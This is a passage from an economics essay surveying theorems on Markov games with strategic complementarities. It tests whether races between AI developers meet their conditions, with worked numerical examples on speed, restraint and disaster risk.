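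If the fix is worth 10 next year and the discount factor is 0.9, the first project adds 3.6 to the expected future payoff and the second adds 2.16. The difference of −1.44 outweighs the +1 from this year's payoff, so the projects are substitutes. If the fix is worth 5, the difference is −0.72, which does not outweigh the +1, so the projects are complements.

The sign therefore depends on the continuation value, which is unknown until the game is solved. In an earlier version of the same paper, Watanabe and Yamashita (2010) give conditions that are sufficient when every stage has complementarities: expected continuation values must be supermodular in a player's own actions and have increasing differences between those actions and its rivals' actions. They point out that these conditions cannot be checked from the initial description of the game.

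The usual solution is to require complementarity in the transition rule, which gives the probability of each state next period. Suppose one safety project alone finds the fix with probability 0.1 and two together find it with probability 0.4. The first project adds 0.1 and the second adds 0.3, so the projects are now complements in their future benefits whenever the fix has positive value.

The same reasoning works with more than two states. Suppose the state can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and these are worth 0, 3, 4 and 10. The expected value is

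3·P(s′ ≥ 1) + 1·P(s′ ≥ 2) + 6·P(s′ ≥ 3).

If each of these probabilities has increasing differences in the players' actions, so does the sum, because its weights are all positive. The weights are positive whenever higher states are worth more, so the value function needs no other property.

This removes the convexity requirement that caused problems in races with a finite number of stages, but it requires a demanding condition on the transition, which must hold at every threshold. Suppose each player adds either 0 or 1 to a common stock, with no randomness. One addition is enough to bring the stock to 1, so a second has no effect on whether the stock reaches that threshold, and the condition fails. The simple accumulation used in many textbook models is therefore ruled out.

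### Curtat's theorem

Curtat (1996), in *Markov equilibria of stochastic games with complementarities*, combined these ideas into a theorem for games with an infinite horizon. Players may have several actions each, and the state may have several components, such as one capability level for each developer. Vives and Vravosinos summarise his assumptions:

- Payoffs are smooth and have complementarities in every period. A player also gains from higher actions by its rivals and from a higher state.
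- The transition is smooth and has complementarities too. Higher actions and a higher state today make higher states more likely tomorrow.
- Both payoffs and transitions satisfy a strict dominant diagonal condition, which limits how strongly players react to each other.

The complementarities make the one-period game supermodular. They also mean that a higher state raises a player's gain from a higher action, so equilibrium actions rise with the state.

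But this works only if the guess v itself rises with the state. Positive spillovers and the benefits of a higher state guarantee that an increasing guess leads to another increasing guess. In a high state, a player could keep the action it would have chosen in a low state. It would benefit from its rivals' higher actions, and the higher state would improve both its payoff this period and its prospects for the next. The player would therefore earn at least as much as in the low state, and its best action would earn at least that much.

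The argument requires positive spillovers. Without them, a better state would still lead the rivals to choose higher actions, but these could hurt the player more than the better state helps. The value of the game might then fall as the state rises, and complementarity in the transition would work against complementarity in the one-period game. The assumption is restrictive if the state contains each player's own stock, because a player must then gain when a rival's stock grows.

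The dominant diagonal condition has a different purpose. If each player has a single action, it requires that

∂²π/∂aᵢ² + Σ ∂²π/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ < 0,

where π is player i's payoff and the sum runs over its rivals' actions. In a two-player game, this means that the slope of the best reply is below 1. The one-period game then has only one equilibrium. The condition also limits how quickly that equilibrium can move. If the sum above is always at most −μ, and one more unit of the state changes the marginal gain from an action by at most κ, no equilibrium action changes by more than κ/μ. Mathematicians call functions with such a limit on their steepness Lipschitz continuous.

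Curtat needed these properties to prove that the guessing process has a fixed point, a guess that the process returns unchanged. He used Schauder's theorem, by which a continuous map from a compact, convex set into itself has a fixed point. Increasing functions with common limits on their size and steepness form such a set. But if the one-period game had several equilibria, a slight change in the guess could make the players jump from one to another, so the map might not be continuous.

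The resulting equilibrium is stationary, and each player's actions and value increase in the state. This gives intertemporal complementarity. If one player's state is higher today, everyone chooses at least as high an action, which makes higher states more likely for everyone tomorrow. The result does not give contemporaneous complementarity, which requires value functions with increasing differences in the players' states. Vives (2009) obtains such value functions for a finite number of stages, but only by imposing his convexity conditions, whereas Curtat needs only that values increase.

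### Weaker conditions from Amir and from Watanabe and Yamashita

Amir (2002), in *Complementarity and diagonal dominance in discounted stochastic games*, applied the same assumptions to finite-horizon games and proved that the Markov equilibrium is unique. These games are also dominance solvable, which means players can find the equilibrium by repeatedly ruling out strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do, so they don't need to trust one another to play a particular equilibrium.

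This uniqueness does not automatically extend to an endless game. When there is a known last period, payoffs after it are zero, so players can reason backwards from there. An endless game has no such starting point, and optimistic and pessimistic expectations can both be self-fulfilling. Amir's survey lists uniqueness over an infinite horizon as an open question even for Levhari and Mirman's fishing model, which has a unique equilibrium for every finite horizon.

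The dominant diagonal condition also excludes increasing returns to effort. With complementarities, the cross-derivatives in the sum are non-negative, so the first term must be negative, which means that each player has diminishing returns to its own action. Because the condition relies on derivatives, it also doesn't apply to discrete choices, such as whether to build a data centre.

Amir (2010), in *Discounted stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, removed the need for diminishing returns by using order rather than concavity to prove that equilibria exist for both finite and infinite horizons. Actions and values still rise with the state, but they may now jump. For example, a laboratory might spend almost nothing until its capability passes a threshold and then spend as much as it can. Amir's examples include firms that learn by doing and firms whose products become more valuable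 as more people use them.

Watanabe and Yamashita prove a similar result for finite games using only elementary mathematics. They work backwards and select the greatest equilibrium of the one-period game at each step. Because they always choose the greatest, the selected equilibrium rises with the state even when others exist. The link between complementarity and monotone behaviour over a finite horizon therefore does not require a unique equilibrium.

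Watanabe and Yamashita's application is less secure. In it, several firms each set a price and invest in the appeal of their own product, and each firm's investment succeeds or fails independently of the others'. When the state has more than one component, the transition condition must hold for every set of states that contains all states above any of its members. They check it only for rectangular sets, in which the appeal of every firm's product is above some minimum. They assume that all the relevant sets are rectangular, but the set of states in which at least one firm has improved its product is not.

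Suppose a firm that invests has a 50 per cent chance of improving its product, and a firm that does not invest has no chance. With two firms, the probability that at least one product improves is 0 if neither invests, 0.5 if one does and 0.75 if both do. The second investment adds less than the first, so the condition fails and the theorem does not cover the example.

The conclusion may still be true for another reason. With two firms, and ignoring price caps and rounding, each firm's last-period profit is proportional to the square of its profit margin, which rises linearly with the appeal of both products. Profits therefore have increasing differences in the two levels of appeal, which makes investments in the previous period complements through the value function rather than the transition.

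The same problem arises whenever each player's investment affects only its own state and random shocks are independent across players. Curtat's shortcut does not apply to such games, and one has to study the values of the states.

### Balbus, Reffett and Woźny's approach

*A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2014) drops many of Curtat's assumptions but assumes a more specific transition. It does not require smooth payoffs, a dominant diagonal or limits on steepness. Such limits rule out some standard payoff functions, such as a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero. The paper also does not require complementarity between actions and states, so equilibrium actions may rise or fall as the state improves.

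They keep complementarity between the players' actions and positive spillovers from rivals' actions. The new assumption is that there is a worst state, labelled 0, which is worth nothing and which the game never leaves. In the simplest version, next period's state is drawn from a distribution λ with probability g(s, a), and the game moves to state 0 with probability 1 − g(s, a). The distribution λ may depend on the current state but not on current actions. The general version has several distributions like λ, each with its own probability.

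Players can therefore influence whether the game continues, but not where it goes if it does. (With several distributions, they can also influence which one applies.) Higher actions raise g, and g must be supermodular in all the actions together, so an increase in one player's action helps more when the others' actions are high. The expected continuation value is

g(s, a) × (the average of v over λ).

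The second factor is a non-negative number, so the product has complementarities whatever the shape of v. Values therefore need not rise with the state.

The worst state also ensures that higher guesses lead to higher actions, which the guessing process needs in order to move steadily in one direction. This is not true in general. Suppose players guess that a low state is worth 0 and a high state is worth 10. If the guesses rise to 8 and 12, the gain from reaching the high state falls from 10 to 4, so players have less reason to try. With Balbus and colleagues' transition, the alternative to continuing is always worth zero, so a higher guess can only increase the incentive to keep the game going.

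The algorithm runs twice. The first run starts from the lowest possible guess, that the future is worth nothing, and selects the least equilibrium of the one-period game at each step. The resulting values are higher than zero, so the next guess and the next equilibrium are higher too. The values keep rising and converge because payoffs are bounded. The second run starts from the highest possible guess and selects the greatest equilibrium at each step, and its values fall until they converge.

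Balbus and colleagues prove that the two limits are the least and greatest stationary Markov equilibria of the endless game. All the others lie between them in both actions and values. One-shot supermodular games also have a least and a greatest equilibrium, which makes them convenient to analyze. The result of j rounds from below is also an equilibrium of the game with j periods, so the least equilibrium of the endless game is the limit of equilibria of finite games as the number of periods grows.

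The theorems also describe a form of complementarity over time. If a player will choose higher actions in a later period, continuing becomes more valuable for everyone, and the others choose higher actions now. This applies to the extremal strategies. It does not contradict Echenique's finding that complementarity between complete plans is rare, because the transition is so special.

The game normally reaches state 0 eventually, and it is certain to end there if the probability of continuing is below 1 in almost every state. The theorem allows for exceptions, including other absorbing states, but it is best suited to games with a real danger of ending. One of Balbus and colleagues' applications is a market for durable goods in which state 0 means that demand has disappeared permanently. When firms charge high prices today, more customers are still waiting to buy tomorrow, particularly if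 every firm does so.

### A partnership that can end

Balbus and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with two partners who each decide in every period whether to put in effort or quit. At the start of the period, both see how much each would earn if they both put in effort. Call a player's own return s. The player's payoff in that period is as follows:

| | The partner puts in effort | The partner quits |
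|---|---|---|
| The player puts in effort | s | s − c |
| The player quits | b | 0 |

Balbus and colleagues set the loss from being left alone to c = 0.8, the benefit of cheating a partner who is still working to b = 0.2, and the discount factor to 0.9. Effort is then worth s − 0.2 more than quitting if the partner works but only s − 0.8 more if the partner quits, so efforts are complements.

Let m be the average of the two players' returns. If both put in effort, the partnership survives with probability m. If only one does, it survives with probability m/4, and if neither does, it ends. If the partnership survives, each player gets a new return, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If it ends, both players earn nothing from then on.

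Because the new returns do not depend on the old ones, the whole guess about the future reduces to a single number W, the total discounted payoff that each player expects just before the draw. Including the future, effort is worth

s − 0.2 + 0.675Wm

more than quitting if the partner works, and

s − 0.8 + 0.225Wm

more if the partner quits. The advantage of having a working partner is therefore 0.6 + 0.45Wm, compared with 0.6 in a single round. The future strengthens complementarity here because survival depends on the square of total effort.

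No player can earn more than 1 per period, and 1 in every period is worth 10 in total, so the upper run starts from 10. The two runs then give these values of W:

| Round | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.301 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.337 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.353 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.360 | 1.06 |
| Limit | 0.365 | 0.865 |

The limits differ, so the game has at least two equilibria. In the greatest equilibrium, both players put in effort after about 91 per cent of draws, and the partnership has a 49 per cent chance of surviving each period. In the least equilibrium, both put in effort after 39 per cent of draws, and the chance of survival is 27 per cent. The players are the same in both cases except for what they expect of each other.

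Concern for the future can also lead a player with a poor return to work. Suppose the returns are 0.1 and 0.6. In a single round, the first player would quit whatever the partner did, so the partner would quit too. In the greatest equilibrium of the endless game, both work. If the partner works, the first player gains about 0.10 by working too, because this preserves a partnership that is likely to bring higher returns later.

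The example depends on efforts being complements in survival. If a single worker kept the partnership alive with probability 0.71m rather than m/4, the second worker would add less to survival than the first. At W = 10 and m = 0.5, efforts would then be substitutes overall, even though they are complements within the period. At W = 1, they would still be complements overall. The true value might be low enough for complementarity to hold in equilibrium, but the algorithm would start outside the range its proof covers.

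### When equilibria rise with the state and with policy

For policy analysis, a regulator needs to know both that a greatest and a least equilibrium exist and which way they move after a tax, a subsidy or a new rule. Balbus and colleagues determine the direction by adding assumptions that bring back much of what they had dropped. Let θ stand for the policy, with higher θ encouraging high actions more strongly.

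Payoffs must increase in the state and in θ, and a higher state or θ must raise the gain from a higher action. The probability of continuing must satisfy the same conditions, and the distribution of the next state must shift upwards as the current state or θ rises. If the state or θ affects which actions are available, higher values must make higher actions possible.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 3.4 of Balbus and colleagues shows that actions and values in both the greatest and least equilibria rise with the state and with θ. To prove this, they compare runs of their algorithm for two policies from the same starting guess. The stronger policy gives at least as high a value in every round, so the limits are in the same order. They knew of no earlier result of this kind for infinite-horizon games with complementarities. Curtat's proof establishes that a fixed point exists, but without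 uniqueness it gives no way to follow a particular equilibrium as the policy changes.

In the partnership, a policy might compensate players whose partners quit, cutting their loss c from 0.8 to 0.6. This raises the gain from effort when the partner quits and does not change it when the partner works, so it satisfies the conditions. In the least equilibrium, W rises from 0.365 to about 0.67, and both players put in effort after 69 per cent of draws, up from 39 per cent. In the greatest equilibrium, W rises only from 0.865 to about 0.867, because players there rarely work alone. As in one-shot games, the theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which can depend almost entirely on which equilibrium the players are in.

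Restoring the smoothness and dominant-diagonal conditions as well limits the steepness of the extremal equilibria. It also makes the algorithm converge at a uniform rate across states, so its numerical errors are easier to control. But the endless game may have several equilibria, even though each one-period game has only one. Balbus and colleagues prove that the values of these equilibria, within the class of increasing functions with a common limit on steepness, form a complete lattice, as equilibria do in a one-shot supermodular game.

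### Very many players

Some of the difficulties disappear when there are so many players that none can noticeably affect the average. A player then has no reason to act today to influence a rival tomorrow, and only needs to predict the average and respond to it. Economists call games like this mean-field games, after a method physicists use for large numbers of particles.

Vives and Vravosinos report that Adlakha and Johari found a largest and a smallest equilibrium in such games with complementarities and an infinite horizon. Players can reach these equilibria through a simple learning process, responding to current conditions without anticipating how others will change. Balbus, Dziewulski and colleagues (2022), in *Markov distributional equilibrium dynamics in games with complementarities and no aggregate risk*, prove existence and comparative statics for a continuum of players with private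 information about themselves. These results suit an industry with thousands of small firms better than a race between a few large laboratories, each of which can change what the others do.

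## Do technology races meet the conditions?

The theorems on Markov games rest on explicit assumptions, so we can check a race against them one by one. A simple example is a race between two developers in which progress lasts. Each developer has a capability level, and its revenue rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. Each year, each developer picks a speed between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of moving up one level that year. The cost of speed depends only on the speed chosen and rises more and more steeply with it. For now, there is no risk of disaster.

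### The assumptions one by one

Watanabe and Yamashita state eight conditions, four on payoffs and four on transitions. Curtat's theorem, as Vives and Vravosinos summarise it, requires much the same conditions plus a dominant diagonal. The table shows whether the race meets these conditions, first with speed as the action and then with restraint. Restraint leads to lower capability, so a higher state in the last column means less capable developers. The verdicts are derived here from the published assumptions, and the papers do not report them.

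| Assumption | Speed as the action | Restraint as the action |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own actions complement each other | Holds, as there is only one action | Holds |
| Own and rival's actions are complements in this year's payoff | Holds weakly, as speeds do not interact within the year | Holds weakly |
| Own action and the state are complements in this year's payoff | Holds weakly, as cost does not depend on capability | Holds weakly |
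| This year's payoff rises with the rival's action | Holds weakly, but fails if a fast rival bids up the price of chips or staff | Holds |
| This year's payoff rises with every part of the state | Fails, because the rival's capability hurts | Fails, because the developer's own capability helps |
| Own and rival's actions are complements in the transition | Fails | Fails |
| Own action and the state are complements in the transition | Fails | Fails |
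| Higher actions and a higher state make higher states likelier next year | Holds | Holds |
| Dominant diagonal (Curtat only) | Payoffs can meet it, but the transition does not | Same |

Two of the transition failures come from how progress accumulates. Speed raises a developer's chance of reaching a given level only when the developer is exactly one step below it. Once the developer is at that level, more speed has no effect on that chance, so speed and the state are not complements at every threshold.

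If each developer's chance of advancing depends only on its own speed, the condition holds between the two developers' actions only if they never advance in the same year. The condition requires increasing differences both in the chance that at least one developer advances and in the chance that both do. The chance that at least one advances equals the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both advance. Because the chance of a joint advance is subtracted, any interaction between the two speeds has opposite signs in the two chances. Both requirements can therefore be met only if the chance of a joint advance has no interaction. That chance is zero whenever either developer stands still, so without interaction it must always be zero. This result holds even if the developers' breakthroughs are correlated.

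### Why neither speed nor restraint gives positive spillovers

The remaining failure comes from rivalry. Curtat's argument depends on each player's value rising with the state. When the action is speed, a higher state includes a more capable rival, which hurts the developer, so the developer's value may fall instead.

Measuring actions as restraint makes the spillovers between them positive, because a developer gains when its rival holds back. But the state must also be reversed so that more restraint still leads to higher states. A higher state then means less capability for both the developer and its rival, and the developer's own capability has the wrong sign because the developer loses when it falls.

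One could instead order the states so that a higher state means more capability for developer 1 and less for developer 2. Developer 1 would then prefer every higher state, and developer 2 every lower one. No ordering works for both, because the theorems require higher actions to lead to states that every player prefers, including the player who acts. Speeding up leads to states that the developer likes and its rival dislikes, and restraint does the opposite. Summarising the race in a single number does not solve the problem. Amir's theorem without a dominant diagonal allows only a one-dimensional state, and the obvious candidate, developer 1's lead over developer 2, is good for one and bad for the other.

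Watanabe and Yamashita avoid this problem in their example of firms that invest in the appeal of their products. They assume that a firm's sales depend on every firm's price but only on its own product's appeal, so a rival's improvement takes no customers away. That is a strong assumption to make about AI developers. Escobar ran into a similar obstacle in a Markov game between firms that choose quantities, and found earlier existence results unsatisfactory because of the conditions they place on rivals' actions and the transition.

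Some actions within a race fit the conditions better. If developers publish their safety research, each project adds to a stock of methods that all of them can use and benefit from, so positive spillovers hold in both the actions and the state. The transition must also make the projects complements, and it does not if two laboratories are likely to find the same fix.

### Treating disaster as the worst state

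The theorem of Balbus and colleagues avoids this problem because it does not require values to rise with the state, so a developer can be worse off when its rival is more capable. The theorem instead requires an absorbing worst state. A natural candidate is a disaster that permanently ends everyone's profits, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

The action then has to be restraint, since higher actions must make survival more likely. If survival can take several forms, such as "developer 1 leads" and "developer 2 leads", more restraint by anyone must never lower the probability of any form, and each probability must be supermodular in everyone's restraint. Restraint also must not affect what happens within a form, such as the size of the lead.

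A race can meet these conditions if no competitor's restraint changes who leads. Suppose restraint means testing a model longer before release. Longer testing reduces both this year's revenue and the risk of disaster, but it doesn't affect the chips and talent that determine next year's ranking. Survival then means only avoiding disaster, which restraint makes more likely.

The conditions usually fail if a developer loses its lead by holding back. Suppose the chance of survival is 50 per cent if both developers race, 65 per cent if one holds back and 90 per cent if both do. If both race, each is equally likely to lead, so developer 1 has a 25 per cent chance of surviving and leading. Suppose that if developer 1 alone holds back, its chance of leading, given survival, falls to 30 per cent. Its chance of surviving and leading then falls to 19.5 per cent, so the theorem does not apply, even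 though disaster has become less likely.

The conditions can still hold despite a small loss of position. In this example, developer 1's chance of leading could fall to about 38.5 per cent before the extra chance of survival stopped making up for it. But this margin depends on the risk being large. If holding back raised the chance of survival only from 98 to 99 per cent, the chance of leading could fall only from 50 to 49.5 per cent.

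Progress causes the same difficulty even when it does not change the ranking. If restraint delays a new generation of models, it lowers the chance that both survive and have the new generation, unless the gain in safety is large enough. In a race with a finish line, restraint likewise lowers the chance that somebody finishes safely this year.

The disaster must also be the worst outcome. Balbus and colleagues set the value of this absorbing state at zero and assume that payoffs are never negative, which seems to exclude developers that lose money. But they note that the state can have another value as long as no outcome is worse. A developer with years of losses ahead can therefore meet the condition if a disaster would cost it more than those losses.

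### How the risk depends on the two speeds

Even if restraint affects only survival, the developers' restraint need not be complementary. If the probability of survival depends only on the sum of their speeds, x₁ + x₂, its cross-derivative equals its second derivative with respect to that sum. The survival probability therefore has increasing differences if it is convex in total speed and decreasing differences if it is concave. The sign is the same for restraint as for speed.

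A common convex form for the chance of survival is exp(−k(x₁ + x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are the developers' speeds and k measures the danger of speed. Each developer's speed multiplies the chance of survival by a factor below 1, so slowing down raises that chance more when the rival is also slow. A concave form fits a world where safeguards can handle one fast developer but not two.

The table compares four forms when each speed is either 0 (slow) or 1 (fast). All four give a survival probability of about 82 per cent if both developers are fast.

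| Chance of survival | One fast | Both fast | Gain from slowing if the rival is slow | Gain from slowing if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−0.1(x₁ + x₂)) | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| 1 − 0.045(x₁ + x₂)² | 0.955 | 0.820 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| exp(−0.05(x₁ + x₂)²) | 0.951 | 0.819 | 0.049 | 0.132 |
| exp(−0.2 × the higher speed) | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.181 | 0 |

The exponential alone does not guarantee complementarity. In the third row, the hazard rises with the square of total speed, and slowing down matters most when the rival is fast. If survival is exp(−H), where H is a function of total speed, increasing differences require the square of H's slope to be at least as large as its second derivative. A hazard proportional to total speed always meets this condition because its second derivative is zero.

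In the last row, only the faster developer's speed matters, a little like Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the risk depends on the more capable developer. Restraint is then complementary whatever the shape of the curve, provided that survival falls with speed, because slowing down helps only once the rival has slowed.

Placing the first two forms in an endless game shows how the difference affects behaviour. A slow developer earns 1 a year, a fast one earns 1.6, and the discount factor is 0.9. A disaster ends all future earnings, and the developers' positions never change.

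With the first form, the game meets the assumptions of Balbus and colleagues and has two equilibria. In one, both developers are always slow and each expects to earn a total of 10. Going fast for a year would earn a developer an extra 0.6 that year but reduce its expected future earnings by 0.86 (0.9 × 10 × 0.095). In the other, both are always fast and each expects to earn only 6.08. Slowing down for a year would reduce a developer's earnings that year by 0.6 and raise its expected future earnings by only 0.47.

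Most of the difference between 0.86 and 0.47 comes from the value of surviving rather than the survival probabilities. A developer that expects reckless behaviour later has less to protect now. If survival were still worth 10, slowing down against a fast rival would save 0.77. This change in the value of surviving matters because the interaction within a year becomes tiny when the risk is small. With k at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the gains from slowing against a slow and a fast rival differ by only 0.0001.

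With the second form, and only the two speeds to choose from, one developer is fast and the other slow in equilibrium, with expected totals of 11.39 and 7.12. If both chose the same speed, either could gain by switching.

Suppose a rule forces developer 1 to be slow. With the first form, developer 2's best response is to be slow too, even if both were fast before, but with the second form it is to be fast. When both developers are slow, or both are fast, the two forms give practically the same risk, so a regulator could not use data from those two situations to predict developer 2's response.

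Balbus and colleagues also have a version of their theorem that covers the second form. When all players are alike, it does not require complementarity between players if the survival probability is concave in the actions and each payoff is concave in the player's own action. A greatest and a least symmetric equilibrium still exist. Their example is the private provision of a public good, in which people free-ride on one another.

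Suppose the developers can choose any speed x between 0 and 1, with earnings of 1 + 0.6x. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each picks a speed of about 0.37. If both expect to return to this equilibrium after a given year, each developer's best reply that year is 0.74 minus its rival's speed. If a one-year rule cuts one developer's speed by 0.1, the other raises its own by 0.1 and the risk does not change. An equilibrium theorem of this type can therefore apply to a race in which restraint by one developer has no effect on safety.

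### Relabelling the actions

With two players, reversing the scale for one player's action turns strategic substitutes into complements. This also works for the race with concave survival and two speeds. If we measure developer 1's action by speed and developer 2's by restraint, the largest equilibrium has developer 1 fast and developer 2 slow, and the smallest has developer 1 slow and developer 2 fast.

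But relabelling removes the positive spillovers, because developer 1 gains from developer 2's restraint while developer 2 loses from developer 1's speed. The two therefore disagree about which equilibrium is best, and the dynamic theorems still don't apply.

With three developers, the method fails if the speeds of every pair are substitutes, because at least two developers must count their actions in the same direction, and those two remain substitutes.

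More elaborate orderings can make almost any game look complementary. In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2001) asked when best replies rise under some ordering. He allowed orderings of whole combinations of actions, so "higher" need not mean faster or slower for any particular player. He found that every game with at least two equilibria in which nobody randomises has such an ordering. A game with only one such equilibrium has such an ordering if repeated best replies never cycle, subject to some technical qualifications.

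His construction for games with several equilibria is almost a trick. It ranks one equilibrium below every other combination of strategies and another above, and leaves the rest unranked against each other. Every comparison therefore involves one of these two equilibria, and because best replies map each of them to itself, they can never reverse the order.

The outcomes of the race with concave survival could be ordered so that "developer 1 fast, developer 2 slow" is the lowest and "developer 1 slow, developer 2 fast" is the highest. The theorem that all equilibria lie between the smallest and the largest would still hold, but it would rule out no outcomes, because every possible outcome lies in that range. Echenique concluded that "the predictive power of complementarities alone is very weak". One of his examples is even a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

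Some games lack strategic complementarity however their actions are ordered. In matching pennies, one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, so best replies cycle forever. A race would have this structure if a follower wanted to copy the leader's approach while the leader wanted to be different. Echenique showed that, apart from knife-edge cases, the only two-player, two-action games like this are those with no equilibrium unless players randomise.

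Complementarity becomes informative again when it is used to explain how behaviour responds to a change. Echenique gives examples in which no ordering both keeps best replies increasing and places the new equilibrium above the old one. The ordering therefore needs to come from the policy question. If a regulator wants to know whether slowing one developer slows the others, all developers' actions have to be ordered the same way, by speed or by restraint. Vives and Vravosinos likewise consider orderings chosen after the game is solved to be of little practical use.

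### Complementarity without the conditions

All these theorems give only sufficient conditions, so a race that fails them may still have strategic complements, as some of Feng and Sabarwal's two-stage games do.

Balbus and colleagues give an example in which their method works even though one of its stated assumptions, positive spillovers, fails. Households decide how much to invest while a government sets a tax, and the government's payoff does not always rise with investment. The method only needs the spillover to be positive at an equilibrium, and in this example it is. Households there have already weighed the cost of investing against their own future benefit, but the government also values future public spending, so a little more investment would help the government.

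Speeds can also be complementary in the race at the start, even though it fails several of the conditions in the table. Suppose next year's positions have the same values as in the earlier example of laboratories with strong and weak models, so advancing adds 2 if the rival stays put and 3 if the rival advances. If the discount factor is 0.9 and moving at speed x costs 2x², the developer's best speed is 0.45 + 0.225 times its rival's, so it speeds up when its rival does.

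In the variant where two strong laboratories compete away most of the profit, a developer's best speed is 0.45 minus 0.225 times its rival's speed. Both versions violate the same assumptions for the same reasons. Whether a faster rival makes a developer speed up or slow down depends on the values of the positions, which have to be found by solving the particular race.

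## Costly adjustment and learning by doing

*Strategic incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Jun and Vives, 2004) works out in full how, when two firms compete on price, the cost of changing output can turn complementarity into intertemporal substitutability.

### The steady state when change is costly

Their model is a differential game, in which time is continuous and each player controls how fast its own state changes. Firm 1's state y₁ is its price or its output, and at each moment the firm earns revenue R₁(y₁, y₂), net of production costs. It also pays an adjustment cost, which is zero when its state is constant and rises more and more steeply with the speed of change. Both firms discount the future at rate r. They compete only for position in a market, with no discovery to make and no finish line.

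The open-loop equilibrium is a useful benchmark because its steady state is the same as the equilibrium of the one-shot game. Very slow changes cost almost nothing, so a firm that expects no reaction from its rivals keeps its state constant only if a small change would not raise its revenue, which is also the condition for a one-shot equilibrium.

In a Markov perfect equilibrium the rival reacts. Let γ be the effect of a higher y₁ on the rate at which firm 2 changes its own state, and let β be the effect of a higher y₂ on that same rate. In a stable equilibrium β is negative, so firm 2 corrects its own deviations. Suppose the market is at rest and firm 1 raises y₁ by a small amount ε and keeps it there. The adjustment cost is proportional to ε² and can be ignored. Firm 2's state begins to drift at rate γε, then slows as β pulls it back. If later moments count for less at rate r, the average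 change in y₂ is γε/(r − β). Firm 1 has no reason to move only if

∂R₁/∂y₁ + (∂R₁/∂y₂) × γ/(r − β) = 0.

A one-shot game has only the first term. The second term is the value of influencing the rival, and it is zero if the rival does not react or if the firms care only about the present.

This condition leads to Jun and Vives's Proposition 2.1. For two identical firms with a single one-shot equilibrium, a stable, symmetric Markov steady state lies above the one-shot level if ∂R₁/∂y₂ and γ have the same sign, and below it if they have opposite signs.

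In a technology race, a rival's higher capability normally hurts a developer, so ∂R₁/∂y₂ is negative. Intertemporal substitutability then leads both developers to build more than they would in the one-shot game, because each hopes to discourage the other from building. Intertemporal complementarity leads them to build less, because a developer gains less from advancing if it expects its rival to match any advance.

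### Four combinations of competition and cost

Jun and Vives used a linear-quadratic version of the model to find the sign of γ. Revenue is (a − by₁ + cy₂)y₁, where c is positive if firms set prices for competing products and negative if they set quantities. The adjustment cost is λ/2 times the square of the speed of change. Each of the four cases below has exactly one stable, symmetric equilibrium in which firms react linearly to the states.

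| Firms choose | Costly to change | One-shot relation | Relation over time | Long-run result compared with one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Production | Substitutes | Substitutes | Larger outputs |
| Prices | Prices | Complements | Complements | Higher prices |
| Prices | Production | Complements | Substitutes | Lower prices |
| Quantities | Prices | Substitutes | Complements | Smaller outputs |

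Whether firms' choices are strategic substitutes or complements over time depends entirely on what is costly to change, whichever variable the firms compete in. When production is costly to change, the choices are substitutes and the market is more competitive, while costly price changes make them complements and the market less competitive.

The one-shot relation still holds in the first two rows, where the firm pays to change the same variable it chooses. The firm adjusts at the speed where the marginal cost of changing equals the value of a slightly higher state. If a higher rival state raises that value, the firm raises its own state faster. Contemporaneous and intertemporal complementarity therefore occur together in these cases.

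Neither firm in those two rows responds to how fast the other is moving at that moment. Lambertini and Mantovani (2004), in *Identifying Reaction Functions in Differential Oligopoly Games*, showed that this happens whenever the players' current actions do not interact, either in payoffs or in how the states change. Each player's best action at any instant then does not depend on what the other is doing at that instant, although best replies may reappear in the steady state. If an AI race were like this, it would make little sense to ask whether two developers' rates of investment are complements today, because each would be responding to the stock of chips or capability that the other had already built.

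### Reading the sign from the payoffs

In many races where each firm's adjustment costs depend only on its own changes, the sign of its response to a rival can be found without solving for the equilibrium. *Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games* (Figuières, 2004) studies two players who invest in stocks that may depreciate, with quadratic payoffs and investment costs. In a linear Markov equilibrium, a player's investment rises with the rival's stock if the cross-derivative of the current payoff with respect to the two stocks is positive, and falls if it is negative.

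Figuières also compared the steady states with the one the players would choose if they maximised their joint payoff. The Markov outcome is closer to this joint optimum than the open-loop outcome under complementarity, and further from it under substitutability. One example is Stanley Reynolds's model, in which two firms build production capacity and each firm's capacity makes the other's less valuable. In Figuières's numerical version, the firms would jointly choose 10 units each, but they build 12.5 if they commit to a path at the start and 13.06 if they can react.

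Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model of an arms race gives the opposite result. Each country's security depends only on the gap between its stock of weapons and its rival's, and each increase in its lead adds less security than the last. An extra weapon is therefore worth more to a country when its rival has more weapons, so the stocks are complements. Suppose an extra weapon is worth 1 when the stocks are equal, the discount and depreciation rates are both 10 per cent, and the remaining parameters equal 1. Solving Figuières's equations for these values gives 50 weapons per country in the open-loop equilibrium and about 13.7 in the Markov equilibrium. The countries would choose no weapons if they decided jointly.

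The large reduction occurs because each country expects the other to match it, which requires each to see what the other has. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw therefore favoured a treaty that makes weapons stocks observable. In the capacity example, the same transparency would lead both firms to build more.

Whether AI developers' capabilities are complements depends largely on how the value of a lead changes with its size. When payoffs depend only on the lead, capabilities are complements if a bigger lead has diminishing returns, as in the arms race, and substitutes if returns increase because the leader takes nearly the whole market. Figuières's theorem does not cover the case of increasing returns, since it assumes diminishing returns to a player's own stock.

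### How price competition becomes a contest to be large

The third row of the table lies outside Figuières's class because each firm's price affects the other's adjustment costs. When one firm cuts its price, it takes customers from the other, which then has to reduce its output. Jun and Vives assume that firms hold no inventories and always serve everyone who wants to buy at the posted price, so neither firm can avoid these changes in output.

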